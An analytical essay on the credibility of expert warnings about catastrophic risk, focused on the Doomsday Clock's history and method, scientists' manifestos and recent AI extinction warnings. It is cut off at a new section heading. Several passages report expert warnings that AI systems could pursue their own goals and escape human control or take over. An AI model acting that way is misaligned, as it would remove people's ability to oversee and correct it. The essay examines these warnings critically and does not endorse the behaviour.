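# Can expert alarm signals about catastrophic risk stay credible over decades?

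## What is an expert alarm signal, and when does it tell us anything?

An expert alarm signal is a public warning from experts that a danger is high or rising. Since the atomic bombings of 1945, scientists have issued such warnings about nuclear war, environmental collapse, engineered disease and artificial intelligence (AI). These warnings are hard to judge because the worst outcome has never happened. A weather service can compare its tornado warnings with what followed many times a year, but nobody can do this for warnings about extinction risk, the chance that a cause such as AI or nuclear war ends the human species.

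Expert alarm signals come in three forms. The first is a standing gauge, a fixed scale on which experts reset a reading at intervals. The best known is the Doomsday Clock, a drawing of a clock face on which midnight stands for man-made global catastrophe. It is published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine and nonprofit founded in 1945 by veterans of the wartime bomb project. A board of experts sets the hands every year. In January 2026 it chose the setting closest to midnight so far, and the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) explains the decision.

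A signed statement is a short text about a danger, issued once, that gets its force from the people who sign it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists.

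An individual warning comes from one expert. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, gave one in Toronto in November 2026, just after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened three nights of lectures by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", which he considered his most important sentence.

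### Scientists' manifestos since 1955

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a warning about hydrogen bombs to reporters in London. Its 11 signers included Albert Einstein, for whom it was one of his last public acts. The warning led to a conference of scientists at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, according to Pugwash's *Manifesto*, an account by the organisation named after the place. The full text, in Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), is more careful than its reputation. The signers reported that the best authorities all thought a war with H-bombs might end the human race, but that none of them called the worst results certain.

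The next landmark warning had far more signers and a wider subject. Kendall (1992), in *1992 World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, said people and nature were "on a collision course" and described damage to the atmosphere, water, oceans, soil, forests and living species. The number of signers depends on when they were counted. Peace Magazine's *World scientists' warning to humanity*, printed within a year of the release, gave 1,575, including 101 Nobel laureates, and said the media had virtually ignored the document. The Union of Concerned Scientists (1994), the American group that organised the warning, reported more than 1,600 from 70 countries, and its website now gives about 1,700.

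Twenty-five years later, a group of ecologists wrote a successor, *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* (Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, 2017). It had 15,364 signers from 184 countries, and the number later rose to nearly 20,000, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Close to 20,000 scientists now signed the second warning to humanity*. Unusually for a manifesto, it reviewed the trends since the earlier one. Emissions of ozone-depleting gases had fallen 68% since 1992. Most of the other trends had got worse: annual carbon dioxide emissions were up 62%, the number of oxygen-starved "dead zones" in the sea was up 75%, and an index of vertebrate populations was down 29%.

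Part of the growth from 11 names to more than 15,000 reflects whom the organisers invited to sign, rather than stronger evidence. For the 1992 text, the Union of Concerned Scientists approached members of the leading scientific academies. For a later warning on climate, the Alliance of World Scientists, the network that grew out of the 2017 notice, invites scientists of any discipline, including graduate students, and takes a signature to mean general agreement. Signers who have all read the same few papers also don't provide thousands of independent judgements. A long list shows that a view has support well beyond a handful of eccentrics, but it is weaker evidence that the view is right.

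### Alarm, forecast and call to action

An alarm can warn people that a danger is high or rising. It doesn't have to give the probability and date of a specific event, as a forecast does, or ask people to do something, as a call to action does.

The editors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists once clearly separated alarm from prediction. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, they told Americans not to expect atomic bombs "a month or year from now", but thought they had reason to be "deeply alarmed", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. Four years later, after both superpowers had tested thermonuclear weapons, the distinction was less clear. The editors wrote that "only a few more swings of the pendulum" remained before atomic explosions would strike midnight for Western civilisation. That sounds like a prediction, but it gives no date or probability,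 so no one could show it was wrong.

The Bulletin's official position is that the Clock is "not a forecasting tool". Kennette Benedict, the Bulletin's publisher until 2015, says so in a set of questions and answers available as Transcend's *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015). She compares the Bulletin to a doctor who makes a diagnosis from test results and from things that are harder to measure. The comparison is only partly apt, because doctors know what a symptom means from seeing what happened to many earlier patients, and the Bulletin has only one world to observe.

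Many warnings mix all three elements. Christiano's lecture raised an alarm and also described a defined event, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and be in control, and no human, including the US president, could stop them. He gave a timeframe of three years and a probability of "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He also called for people to start reacting immediately. Within days he had added a second forecast and a more specific request. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and that he wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security is too weak to prevent theft. Hinton, who shared the stage in Toronto, only raised an alarm. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he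 said superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and nobody knows how to keep it under control.

The 1992 warning is just as mixed. Its signers warned "all humanity of what lies ahead", said the chance to avert the threats would be lost within one or a few decades, and cited a World Bank estimate that population would not level off below 12.4 billion. They then made demands in five areas, from fossil fuels to women's control over their reproductive decisions.

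An alarm that comes with a forecast or a remedy can lose credibility because of them. If the forecast gets the date wrong, people may discard the alarm too, and readers who dislike the remedy have a motive to doubt the danger. Forecasts that depend on conditions can also be hard to test. Christiano's coin-flip estimate assumes development at full speed, so if governments slowed development and no takeover followed, the estimate would be neither confirmed nor refuted. A bare alarm is the safest thing for an expert to issue because no outcome can contradict it, but for the same reason the public has little to hold the expert to.

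### What an alarm adds to what people already know

The usual terms for grading warnings come from hazards that recur. A hit is a harmful event that followed a warning, and a miss is a harmful event that came without one. A false alarm is a warning that no harmful event followed. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms.

Two further quantities decide how far an alarm should change anyone's mind. The base rate is how often the danger is present, before any warning is taken into account. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the alarm sounds when danger is present than when it is absent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them:

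$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{danger}) \, P(\text{danger})}{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{danger}) \, P(\text{danger}) + P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{calm}) \, P(\text{calm})}$$

Suppose one year in ten is dangerous, so that 1,000 years contain 100 dangerous years and 900 calm ones. We can then compare an alarm that is nearly always on with a more selective one.

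| | Near-constant alarm | Selective alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds in dangerous years | 95 of 100 (95%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Sounds in calm years | 810 of 900 (90%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Likelihood ratio | about 1.06 | 8 |
| Chance of danger when it sounds | 95 of 905 (10.5%) | 80 of 170 (47%) |
| Chance of danger when it is silent | 5 of 95 (5.3%) | 20 of 830 (2.4%) |

Before hearing either alarm, a well-informed person would put the chance of danger at 10%. The near-constant alarm raises it to about 10.5%, and the selective one to about 47%. An alarm that is almost always on therefore carries almost no information, even in the dangerous years, when what its operators say is true. Someone who judged the alarms only by how many dangerous years they missed would wrongly prefer the near-constant one, because it catches 95 and the selective one catches only 80. The near-constant alarm is more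 informative when it stops, since silence cuts the probability of danger roughly in half, but it is silent in fewer than one year in ten.

The base rate matters as much as the quality of the alarm. If only one year in a hundred is dangerous, the same selective alarm raises the probability of danger from 1% to about 7.5%, so most of the years in which it sounds are calm.

Catastrophic risks add another complication, because a dangerous year can pass without a catastrophe. Suppose a dangerous year carries a 5% chance of disaster and a calm year none. Even a perfect alarm, one that sounded in every dangerous year and in no other, would have a false alarm ratio of 95% by the ordinary definition, because no disaster would follow 95% of its warnings. This is tolerable for tornadoes because forecasters have enough cases to work out what a good record looks like. There is no such record for nuclear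 war or AI takeover, and the percentages in the table are made up for illustration. The nearest substitute is probably to ask what the experts would have needed to see to stay silent or lower the alarm. If they cannot answer, the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

### High stakes and a low bar

A warning can deserve action even if the disaster it describes is improbable. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a potential failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's contrast between emergency rooms, which accept many false positives to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. For AI that could threaten the human species, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about one in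 10 million, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

The obvious objection is that this rule would forbid almost anything, as long as somebody claimed it could cause a large enough disaster. Price grants that the objection is reasonable in general, but replies that it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny.

That reply seems right, but a low threshold for acting does not make an alarm informative. In the table's example, if a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of a dangerous year exceeds 1%, the 10% base rate already justifies it, and neither alarm changes the decision, whether it sounds or not. If the precaution is worth taking only above 20%, the decision depends each year on whether the selective alarm sounds, while the near-constant alarm still never changes it. Price's principle is therefore mostly a reason to act on the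 base rate. It also creates a tension, because experts who take the stakes seriously will want to sound the alarm on weaker evidence, and the weaker the evidence they accept, the closer their alarm comes to being always on.

### Competence and honesty

Credibility is the audience's belief that a source is both competent and honest. Incompetence and dishonesty both push the likelihood ratio towards 1, because an incompetent expert cannot tell dangerous years from calm ones, while a dishonest expert sounds the alarm even in years they know are calm, to gain money, attention or influence.

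Fairly mild suspicion does a lot of damage. Take the selective alarm again, and suppose listeners think there is a one-in-ten chance that its operators would sound it every year regardless. The alarm now raises the probability of danger to about 32%, where full trust would have taken it to 47%. If listeners think dishonesty as likely as honesty, they get to about 15%. (The same sums apply to a sincere expert who would have been alarmed whatever the evidence.)

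The 1955 manifesto stated that experts' views on the danger did not depend on "politics or prejudices", only on how much each expert knew, and concluded, "We have found that the men who know most are the most gloomy." The line was effective, but readers had no evidence for it beyond the signers' word.

Price's main historical case shows that an audience can reject a good warning from people whose competence is hardly in doubt. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in freezing weather in January 1986 had designed the part they expected to fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation, managers at their own company overruled them, and seven people died. With AI, critics more often question the motives of those giving warnings. Price quotes a *Nature* editorial suggesting that talk of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms.

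A record of accurate forecasts can ease doubts about a speaker's competence, but it cannot show that the speaker is being candid today. For honesty, it matters whether the message is cheap talk, where the speaker loses nothing whether it is true or false, or a costly signal, backed by a sacrifice that someone who did not believe the message would not make. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports the case of Jacob Coxon, who left his research job at Anthropic in alarm. His departure is harder to dismiss as marketing than a signature would be, but it is not evidence that he judged the danger correctly.

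### Why decades make it harder

Trust in a source usually rests on its record, but over decades the people behind the source change. Their successors inherit the credit or blame earned by the original warners, whose judgement they may not share. The editor Eugene Rabinowitch decided every move of the Doomsday Clock until he died in 1973, when a board took over. The Union of Concerned Scientists still hosts the 1992 warning but now describes elements of it as "deeply problematic", especially its focus on population.

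The dangers the Clock covers have also changed. It began as a measure of nuclear danger, and in 2007 the Bulletin's board added climate change and new technologies. The 2026 statement also covers AI and "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules that could evade normal controls on growth. Today's reading of 85 seconds and the 1953 reading of two minutes therefore measure different things. *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, a Scientific American column, pointed out another problem, which is that a hand already three minutes from midnight could not move much further forward if things got worse.

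The event may also never come. Benedict took up this objection in 2015, after 68 years of the Doomsday Clock without a nuclear war. How much those years count against the warners depends on the probability they had in mind. If the true risk of catastrophe were 1% a year, the chance of getting through 68 years unharmed would be about 50%, so having done so would be very weak evidence against the warning. If the risk were 10% a year, the chance would be below one in a thousand. Decades of safety should therefore badly damage the credibility of an expert who claimed 10% a year, but hardly affect that of one who claimed 1%. The effect on an expert who never gave a number is somewhere in between, and listeners will each assume the probability that suits them.

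Benedict's answer was that leaders have so far prevented catastrophe by heeding warnings, negotiating treaties and opening lines of communication with their adversaries. She may well be right. But a warning that works prevents the event that would have proved it right, and someone who never believed in the danger would also have expected 68 years without catastrophe. The problem is worse for extinction risk, since nobody would be left to record that the warning was correct.

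## How is the Doomsday Clock set, and does it track danger?

The Doomsday Clock has run since 1947, and its operators have published a reason for every move, so it offers an unusually long record of how an ongoing gauge of risk behaves. The record is directly relevant to rare global risks, which are the Clock's subject. But it covers only one instrument, and no catastrophe has occurred against which to check the Clock's settings.

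### From a magazine cover to a board decision

In 1947 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was changing from a newsletter to a magazine, and its co-editor Hyman Goldsmith asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf to design a cover. Langsdorf, whose husband was a physicist who had worked on the bomb, first considered the symbol for uranium. After listening to scientists argue about what they had made, she drew a clock to suggest that little time was left. She put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye", as Kennette Benedict quotes her in answers reprinted by Transcend.

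The clock's first setting therefore did not measure danger. Eugene Rabinowitch, the magazine's editor, first moved the hand in response to events in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and he set the clock forward to three minutes to midnight. Rabinowitch was a scientist who spoke fluent Russian and was a leader in the international disarmament movement. He talked to experts inside and outside several governments, decided by himself where the hand should go, and explained his thinking in the magazine.

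The Bulletin's own accounts differ on who took over when he died in 1973. The timeline on its website names the board of directors, but Benedict credits the Science and Security Board, a panel of specialists in nuclear risk, climate and new technology. That panel sets the Clock now. The Bulletin's *Science and Security Board* page lists setting the hands as the panel's first duty and representing the organisation in public, especially to the press, as its second, so the same people set the Clock and publicise it. They meet twice a year and consult a Board of Sponsors, which had 16 Nobel laureates in 2015 and has eight now. The autumn meeting seems to be the important one, since the board met in Chicago in November 2019 for the January 2020 setting, according to the Bulletin's *2020 Doomsday Clock statement* (2020).

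The Bulletin sets the Clock by comparison with earlier years, without a formula. In The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, a 2022 interview, Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, described the setting as a judgement about "whether humanity is safer or at greater risk compared to prior years". Each setting therefore adjusts the one before, going back to the first, which Langsdorf chose for how it looked on the page. Critics rarely mention that an error in one setting carries into later ones until somebody corrects it, whereas a faulty thermometer reading does not affect the next day's. A board with even a slight bias towards pessimism would move the Clock closer to midnight over the decades even if the danger stayed the same.

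### The reasons for 85 seconds

In January 2026 the board moved the clock from 89 seconds to midnight to 85. In his Reuters report, *Atomic scientists set 'Doomsday Clock' closer to midnight than ever*, Dunham listed the aggressive behaviour of Russia, China and the United States first among the reasons. The board itself blamed a "failure of leadership" and complained that major countries had ignored its warning the year before.

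Nuclear danger took up the most space. The Bulletin's *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026) describes military operations in three theatres "under the shadow of nuclear weapons": the war in Ukraine, the clashes between India and Pakistan in May 2025, and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites that June. New START, the last major treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, was about to expire. The board also objected to Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence with interceptors in space, which it expected to feed an arms race. On climate, it cited record carbon dioxide levels and three summers in four years with more than 60,000 heat-related deaths in Europe. It described the rise of nationalistic autocracy as a "threat accelerant" that makes the other dangers harder to reverse.

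The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes a more modest case about AI than many readers would expect. Its main statement raised concerns about the AI-aided design of new pathogens, the use of AI across the American, Russian and Chinese defence sectors, and the flood of disinformation that AI could worsen. A companion text, the Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026), described AI for military logistics and planning as relatively benign but raised concerns about its use in command and control, above all of nuclear weapons. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might become part of the systems advising that human. The board worried that people could come to depend too heavily on a "black-box" system while formally remaining in charge. It also criticised the Trump administration for revoking an earlier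 executive order on AI safety, and noted that the European Union was under pressure to weaken its AI Act.

Neither text mentions AI systems escaping human control, the danger that Christiano and Hinton described in Toronto. In January 2026 the board treated AI mainly as something that makes war, disease and political confusion worse. The Clock therefore does not measure extinction risk from AI.

People close to the Clock have since used stronger words. Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago physicist and member of the Bulletin, called AI an "extremely urgent threat" in September 2026 and likened its power to that of the atom, according to *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). His interviewer mentioned that some researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 10%, and Holz welcomed the fact that people could at last discuss such risks worldwide.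 The original interview was apparently in USA Today, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) says reported his concerns. A week later, Slovic and Lin (2026) argued in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing systems are dangerous enough. They wrote that in a crisis, AI could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. As of 2022, Herbert Lin was on the board that sets the Clock.

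The next announcement should come in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026). If the board kept to its usual calendar, it held its main discussion in November 2026. Holz's remarks suggest that AI will influence the decision more this time, but they are one person's views and don't indicate how many seconds the clock would move as a result.

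### A scale with little room left

The board and its predecessors have moved the hand 27 times, 19 times forward and eight times back. The pattern changed completely after 1991.

| Period | Moves forward | Average forward move | Moves back | Average backward move | Setting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1991 | 7 | 2 min 43 s | 7 | 4 min 9 s | 17 min |
| 1992–2016 | 6 | 2 min 30 s | 1 | 1 min | 3 min |
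| 2017–2026 | 6 | 16 s | 0 | none | 85 s |

For its first 44 years the hand moved both ways, and the backward moves were larger. The largest came in 1991, after the Cold War had ended and the United States and Soviet Union had signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), when the directors moved the hand back from 10 minutes to midnight to 17. Langsdorf had drawn only the last 15 minutes of the clock face, so they had to place the hand outside that section. Since then the hand has moved forward 12 times and back once, by one minute in 2010.

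The clock's seven-minute move in 1991 was 105 times as large as its four-second move in 2026. Some of this shrinkage was unavoidable because the hand is now so close to midnight. In 2007 the board moved it forward two minutes after North Korea's first nuclear test, amid worry about Iran and, for the first time, climate change. A move of that size today would put the hand 35 seconds past midnight. The board has counted in seconds since 2020, which lets it make more moves within the same remaining distance.

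The recent moves are small even as a share of the time remaining, a measure one could use to defend them. The one-second move in 2025 removed about 1% of that time, and the 2026 move removed 4.5%. Rabinowitch's moves removed 57% in 1949 and a third in 1953. It is hard to believe that any group of people can tell a world at 90 seconds from a world at 89.

The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2026), a disarmament group, defended the latest change by arguing that four seconds only sounds abstract and that the move "signals that risks once considered theoretical are now converging". The direction of the move can convey that message, but the size adds nothing to it. In practice, the board now tells the public each January only whether the clock is closer to midnight, unchanged or further away. The board last moved it further away in 2010. There is still plenty of room to move it back, and after one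 good year the board could in principle move it back further than it has moved it forward in all the bad years since 2015.

### Seven minutes to midnight in October 1962

The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union probably came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. The psychologist Steven Pinker has contrasted this with 2007, a much calmer year, when the Clock was set at five minutes to midnight.

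Benedict replies that too little was known during the crisis about the standoff and how it would end. The historian Alex Wellerstein gives a more practical explanation in Kelvey (2023), *Does the Doomsday Clock actually mean anything?*: the Clock was in the hands of "one guy", and the crisis came and went before he could update it. Rabinowitch said he had never meant the Clock to register the ups and downs of the power struggle, only "basic changes in the level of continuous danger". Consistent with that standard, he moved the hand back to 12 minutes to midnight in 1963, after the two governments installed a direct telephone line and signed a treaty ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

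These replies answer the charge of inconsistency, but they involve conceding that the Clock did not move during what may have been the most dangerous days of its existence, and that it should not be used to compare the danger from one month to the next.

The same thing happened 60 years later, when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Bronson told The Walrus that the Bulletin can move the hand at any time, but chose not to then because the board had already taken the rising tension into account in its 2021 decision. Yet the January 2022 setting had left the hand at 100 seconds to midnight, where it had been for two years. In January 2023 the board moved it to 90 seconds, largely because of the war. Bronson's explanation may be sound, since a war can turn out worse than the tension that preceded it. But outsiders cannot check whether the board had already considered a danger when it left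 the hand in place.

### The unpublished method

*Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock* (Ball, 2023) asked where the formal methodology was and whether anyone had peer-reviewed it. Alex Barasch complained in Slate that the Bulletin neither explained its method nor tried to put numbers on it. When Pinker made a similar attack, Bronson answered that he should learn about the "painstaking and serious process" behind the decision each November.

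A team of Stanford undergraduates more or less took up that suggestion while preparing for an ethics competition. Their coach, Vaidyanathan, described the results in the Bulletin (*Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight*, 2022). He worked for Scott Sagan, a member of the board, and admits that this inclined him to defend the Clock. After several hours each in the Bulletin's archives, the students were convinced that the board had thought hard about the state of the world, but they could not say how many seconds any event had added or removed. It seemed to their captain, Sarah Yribarren, that the board had found the general mood and "put a number for the vibe". She said she would have been much more willing to believe the result if there had been a rubric for converting events into seconds.

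Benedict says the board uses data on the number and kinds of nuclear weapons, carbon dioxide levels, ocean acidity and the rate of sea level rise, and also considers whether governments keep their agreements. The Bulletin has never published the weights it gives these factors, so even readers who accept every fact in the annual statement cannot derive the clock's setting from it or tell when the board has made a mistake by its own standards.

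Michael Rühle, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, goes further in *The Trouble with Doomsday* (2017) and doubts that the people involved have the right expertise. He argues that designing a bomb doesn't make a physicist an authority on deterrence, and that a Nobel laureate in biology knows less about it than Thomas Schelling did, who won his prize in economics and spent his life on questions of security. This is a strong criticism of the Clock's early years. It is weaker against the present board, because the laureates sit on the sponsors' board, which is only consulted, while the board that decides has included specialists in nuclear policy such as Sagan. Nobody has a track record in estimating the chance of a nuclear war, so no other group of experts would obviously do better.

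Outsiders can infer part of the method from the Clock's past moves. Rühle quotes the defence analyst Keith Payne, who wrote in 2010 that only nuclear testing and formal arms control seemed to affect the hand. This exaggerates a real pattern. Five of the eight backward moves followed major arms control treaties, in 1963, 1969, 1972, 1988 and 1991. Five of the forward moves, in 1949, 1953, 1974, 1998 and 2007, followed nuclear tests. The main exceptions followed political events, such as the regional wars behind the 1968 move and the revolutions in Eastern Europe behind the 1990 one. Tests and treaties are public, dated events that everyone can verify, and for a long time they gave the Clock something close to a rule, though an unwritten one.

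### One hand for several dangers

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, complained in 2016 that the Clock had become a "grab bag of threats" that could leave people paralysed. Rühle likewise objects to mixing nuclear war with climate change, robotics, genetic engineering and cyberattacks, and questions whether a cyberattack is on a par with a nuclear exchange. The Stanford students thought that adding climate change had made the Clock harder to read because the timescales differ. A nuclear war could begin and end within a day, while climate change does its damage over decades and has no single moment that would count as midnight.

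Benedict answers that the dangers are connected. More nuclear power would reduce emissions but could spread the materials for bombs, and a shortage of fresh water could lead to wars that turn nuclear. She compares asking which threat is greater to standing in a burning house and arguing about whether smoke or a falling timber would be the better way to die. The board similarly argued in 2026 that AI-driven disinformation makes every other problem harder to solve.

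She is right that someone who cares about survival has to care about all of these dangers, but that doesn't mean one number can describe them. If the risk of nuclear war fell in the same year that the risk from AI rose, the hand might not move, and the public would learn of neither change. When the hand does move, people have to read the statement to find out which danger has grown, and readers of the 2026 statement can't tell how much of the four-second change was due to AI.

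Mixing the dangers also makes the hand much less likely to move back. In 1963 and 1972, arms control treaties between the superpowers were enough to move it back. Today a breakthrough on nuclear weapons would have to outweigh whatever had happened that year to the climate, in laboratories and in AI. The board had a good opportunity to move the hand back in January 2016, after governments had concluded both a nuclear deal with Iran and the Paris climate agreement, but left it at three minutes to midnight. Bronson has said that the Clock might have gone back the following year if Donald Trump had not been elected president.

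### Always on alert

Ball's most quoted line is probably "If you're always on red alert, you're never actually on red alert." Because the hand has never been further than 17 minutes from midnight, he compares the Clock to a risk scale that runs from 1 to 100 and never drops below 99. Rühle cites a teacher who asked her students to design their own doomsday clocks. Many resented the physicists' choice to start within the last 15 minutes, and set their own clocks to nine, ten or eleven o'clock.

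Ball's comparison is unfair to the older Clock. The hand's position on a 24-hour dial means little, because Langsdorf drew only a quarter of an hour, and the hand used to move a long way on that shorter scale. If three minutes or less to midnight counts as an alarm, the alarm has been on for roughly 26 of the Clock's 79 years: from 1949 to 1960, from 1984 to 1988, and continuously since January 2015. Until 2015 it was reasonably selective, and people could learn something about relations between the superpowers when it went on or off. Ball's complaint fits the last 12 years much better, since the alarm has been on for the entire adult life of anyone under about 30.

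Daniel Zimmer, a researcher on existential risk at Stanford, told Kelvey that if the danger really has stayed high, the hands are right to be "stuck where they are" and any numbness is the public's own fault. This is logically correct. A smoke detector should keep sounding for as long as there is smoke. But unlike people in a burning house, who can see the smoke, people who look at the Clock have to trust that the board would move the hands back in safer times. The best evidence that it would is that it has done so before, but the last time was 16 years ago.

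In 2026 the board listed several actions that "could pull humanity back from the brink", including talks between the United States and Russia on their arsenals and talks among the three largest powers on AI in nuclear command. It did not promise to move the hand back if governments took them. Later sections use research on false alarms and public opinion to examine whether numbness has set in.

### The charge of partisanship

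Conservative writers have long accused the Bulletin of pushing a political agenda. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* (2026), by the sociologist Anne Hendershott, argues against the latest setting. She argues that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by up to two years, and that a neutral clock would have moved back in response. She also points out that the Bulletin's executive chair, Jerry Brown, is a former governor of California and not a scientist. The board sets the Clock, but Brown does take part in its meetings, including one in Chicago that a Columbia Journalism Review reporter attended.

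Benedict defended the Clock in 2015 by arguing that human survival is not a political agenda, and that the Bulletin had moved the hand away from midnight as often under Republican presidents as under Democratic ones. She could have made a stronger claim, since six of the eight moves away from midnight came under Republicans (1960, 1969, 1972, 1988, 1990 and 1991) and only two under Democrats (1963 and 2010), though the two parties have held the White House for roughly equal numbers of years since 1947. She also said the hand had moved back almost as often as forward, which was already somewhat exaggerated in 2015, when it had moved forward 13 times and back eight.

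The recent record looks less balanced. Five of the six moves since 2017 came while Trump was in office, all of them forward. The 2017 and 2025 moves came within days of his inaugurations, so they mostly reflected the year before he took office, although the 2017 statement also cited his rhetoric on nuclear weapons. The language has also become more pointed. In 2026 the board called on Congress to "repudiate President Trump's war on renewable energy", a demand that will strike many of his voters as partisan, whatever its merits as climate policy.

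The Bulletin's board moved the Clock forward by 30 seconds in January 2017, at the first annual setting after North Korea's two nuclear tests of 2016, and by 20 seconds in 2020. This contradicts an accusation that Hendershott repeats from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the Bulletin moved the Clock over North Korea in 2020, under Trump, but made no comparable move over the 2016 tests, when Barack Obama was president.

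Rühle's criticism is stronger. He says that the keepers of the Clock set it back in 2010 because they expected great things of Obama, which he calls "not analysis but political advocacy". The move was one minute, not several as he claims, but the Bulletin's stated reasons do rely on expected progress. Talks on a successor to START were "nearly complete", negotiators were planning further cuts, and governments at Copenhagen had agreed to limit warming to two degrees. So the board set the Clock back for an unfinished treaty in 2010 but not for two finished agreements in 2016. It may have had good reasons for both decisions, since much else had got worse by 2016, but without a published rule it is difficult to show that politics played no part.

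The strikes on Iran raise the same difficulty. Hendershott thought they had wrecked Iran's nuclear programme, while the board wrote that it was unclear whether they had held Iran back or persuaded it to build a bomb in secret. Both readings are reasonable, and a person's politics will probably predict which one they find more natural. If the Bulletin had stated in advance what kind of event counts as a reduction in danger, the two sides could at least argue about whether it had happened.

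### Can the setting be read as a probability?

Probability forecasts can, at least in principle, be scored against events. The writer Christian Ruhl, quoted by Vaidyanathan, thinks the Clock's "seconds don't translate well to probabilities" and weren't designed to. Vaidyanathan disagrees and says that with a more open process, they could, and perhaps should.

A simple conversion shows what this would involve. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is inversely proportional to the time left, so that half the distance means twice the danger, and suppose it was 1% when the hand stood at seven minutes. With $m$ as the number of minutes to midnight, the chance in any year is

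$$p = 1\% \times \frac{7}{m}$$

This gives a chance of about 0.4% a year at 17 minutes and about 4.9% at 85 seconds. Applied to every year from 1947 to 2026, it puts the chance of coming through the whole period unharmed at about 25%. If the chance at seven minutes was 0.1% instead, today's figure is about 0.5% a year and the chance of coming through is about 87%. We did come through, which favours the lower figure, but only by a factor of about three and a half. That isn't enough to settle which conversion is right, and the Bulletin has endorsed neither.

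Whatever the starting figure, any conversion of this kind makes the present almost five times as dangerous as October 1962 and 12 times as dangerous as the early 1990s. The second comparison can be defended, but the first is very hard to accept for nuclear war alone. Zimmer, who supported the move to 90 seconds in 2023, told Kelvey that the war in Ukraine had raised the danger of nuclear war to its highest level *since* the Cuban missile crisis, which suggests that he would rank the crisis itself higher.

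Other measures don't match the Clock either. A count of newspaper stories about war and threats of war would have risen sharply in October 1962 and fallen back within weeks, while the hand stayed where it was. The number of warheads gives almost the opposite picture. In 1995 the world still had more than 40,000 nuclear weapons, and the hand stood at 14 minutes to midnight. The total is far lower today, but the hand is about ten times closer to midnight. This mismatch isn't necessarily a fault, because fewer weapons in more hostile hands could well be more dangerous, and a war with a few thousand warheads would still be a catastrophe. But it means the setting can't be used to measure the size of the arsenals, current tension or the chance of war in the coming year.

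### The cooperation gap

Simon Beard of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reads the Clock as measuring the gap between the cooperation that the dangers require and the cooperation that governments achieve, which makes better sense of the record. He told Kelvey that the late setting is justified even if the international situation is no worse than in the Cold War, because the world is "further from what is needed".

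Most past settings fit this reading. The hand moved back in 1960 because the superpowers had avoided a direct confrontation over Suez and their scientists had begun to work together, and it moved back for one treaty after another until 1991. It moved forward in 1984, when dialogue between Washington and Moscow had almost stopped. The reading also explains the Cuban missile crisis fairly well, since the crisis changed the immediate danger and cooperation came afterwards. It also explains why the hand can be closer to midnight now than in 1953. With more nuclear powers, a warming climate and AI, the world needs more cooperation than it did then, and in 2026 the board described the collapse of "hard-won global understandings".

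The January 2016 setting is hard to explain on Beard's reading. Two large international agreements had just narrowed the gap between the cooperation needed and the cooperation achieved, yet the hand didn't move. The need for cooperation could have grown just as fast, but the reading is weak because both sides of the gap are matters of judgement, so almost any setting can be made to fit after the event. The nuclear tests of 1949 and 1953 fit only if they are counted as increases in the cooperation needed.

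The reading is also hard to reconcile with what the Bulletin tells the public about danger. In 2020 the board said that the international security situation was more dangerous than ever, "even at the height of the Cold War", and in 2026 it said that the hand was the closest it had ever been to catastrophe. A person who takes 85 seconds to mean that disaster is more likely than ever has understood these statements correctly, but the record supports the narrower claim that a board of experts thinks governments are handling several large dangers badly and have been getting worse at it for most of the time since 1991.

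## What have AI experts warned of in public since 2023?

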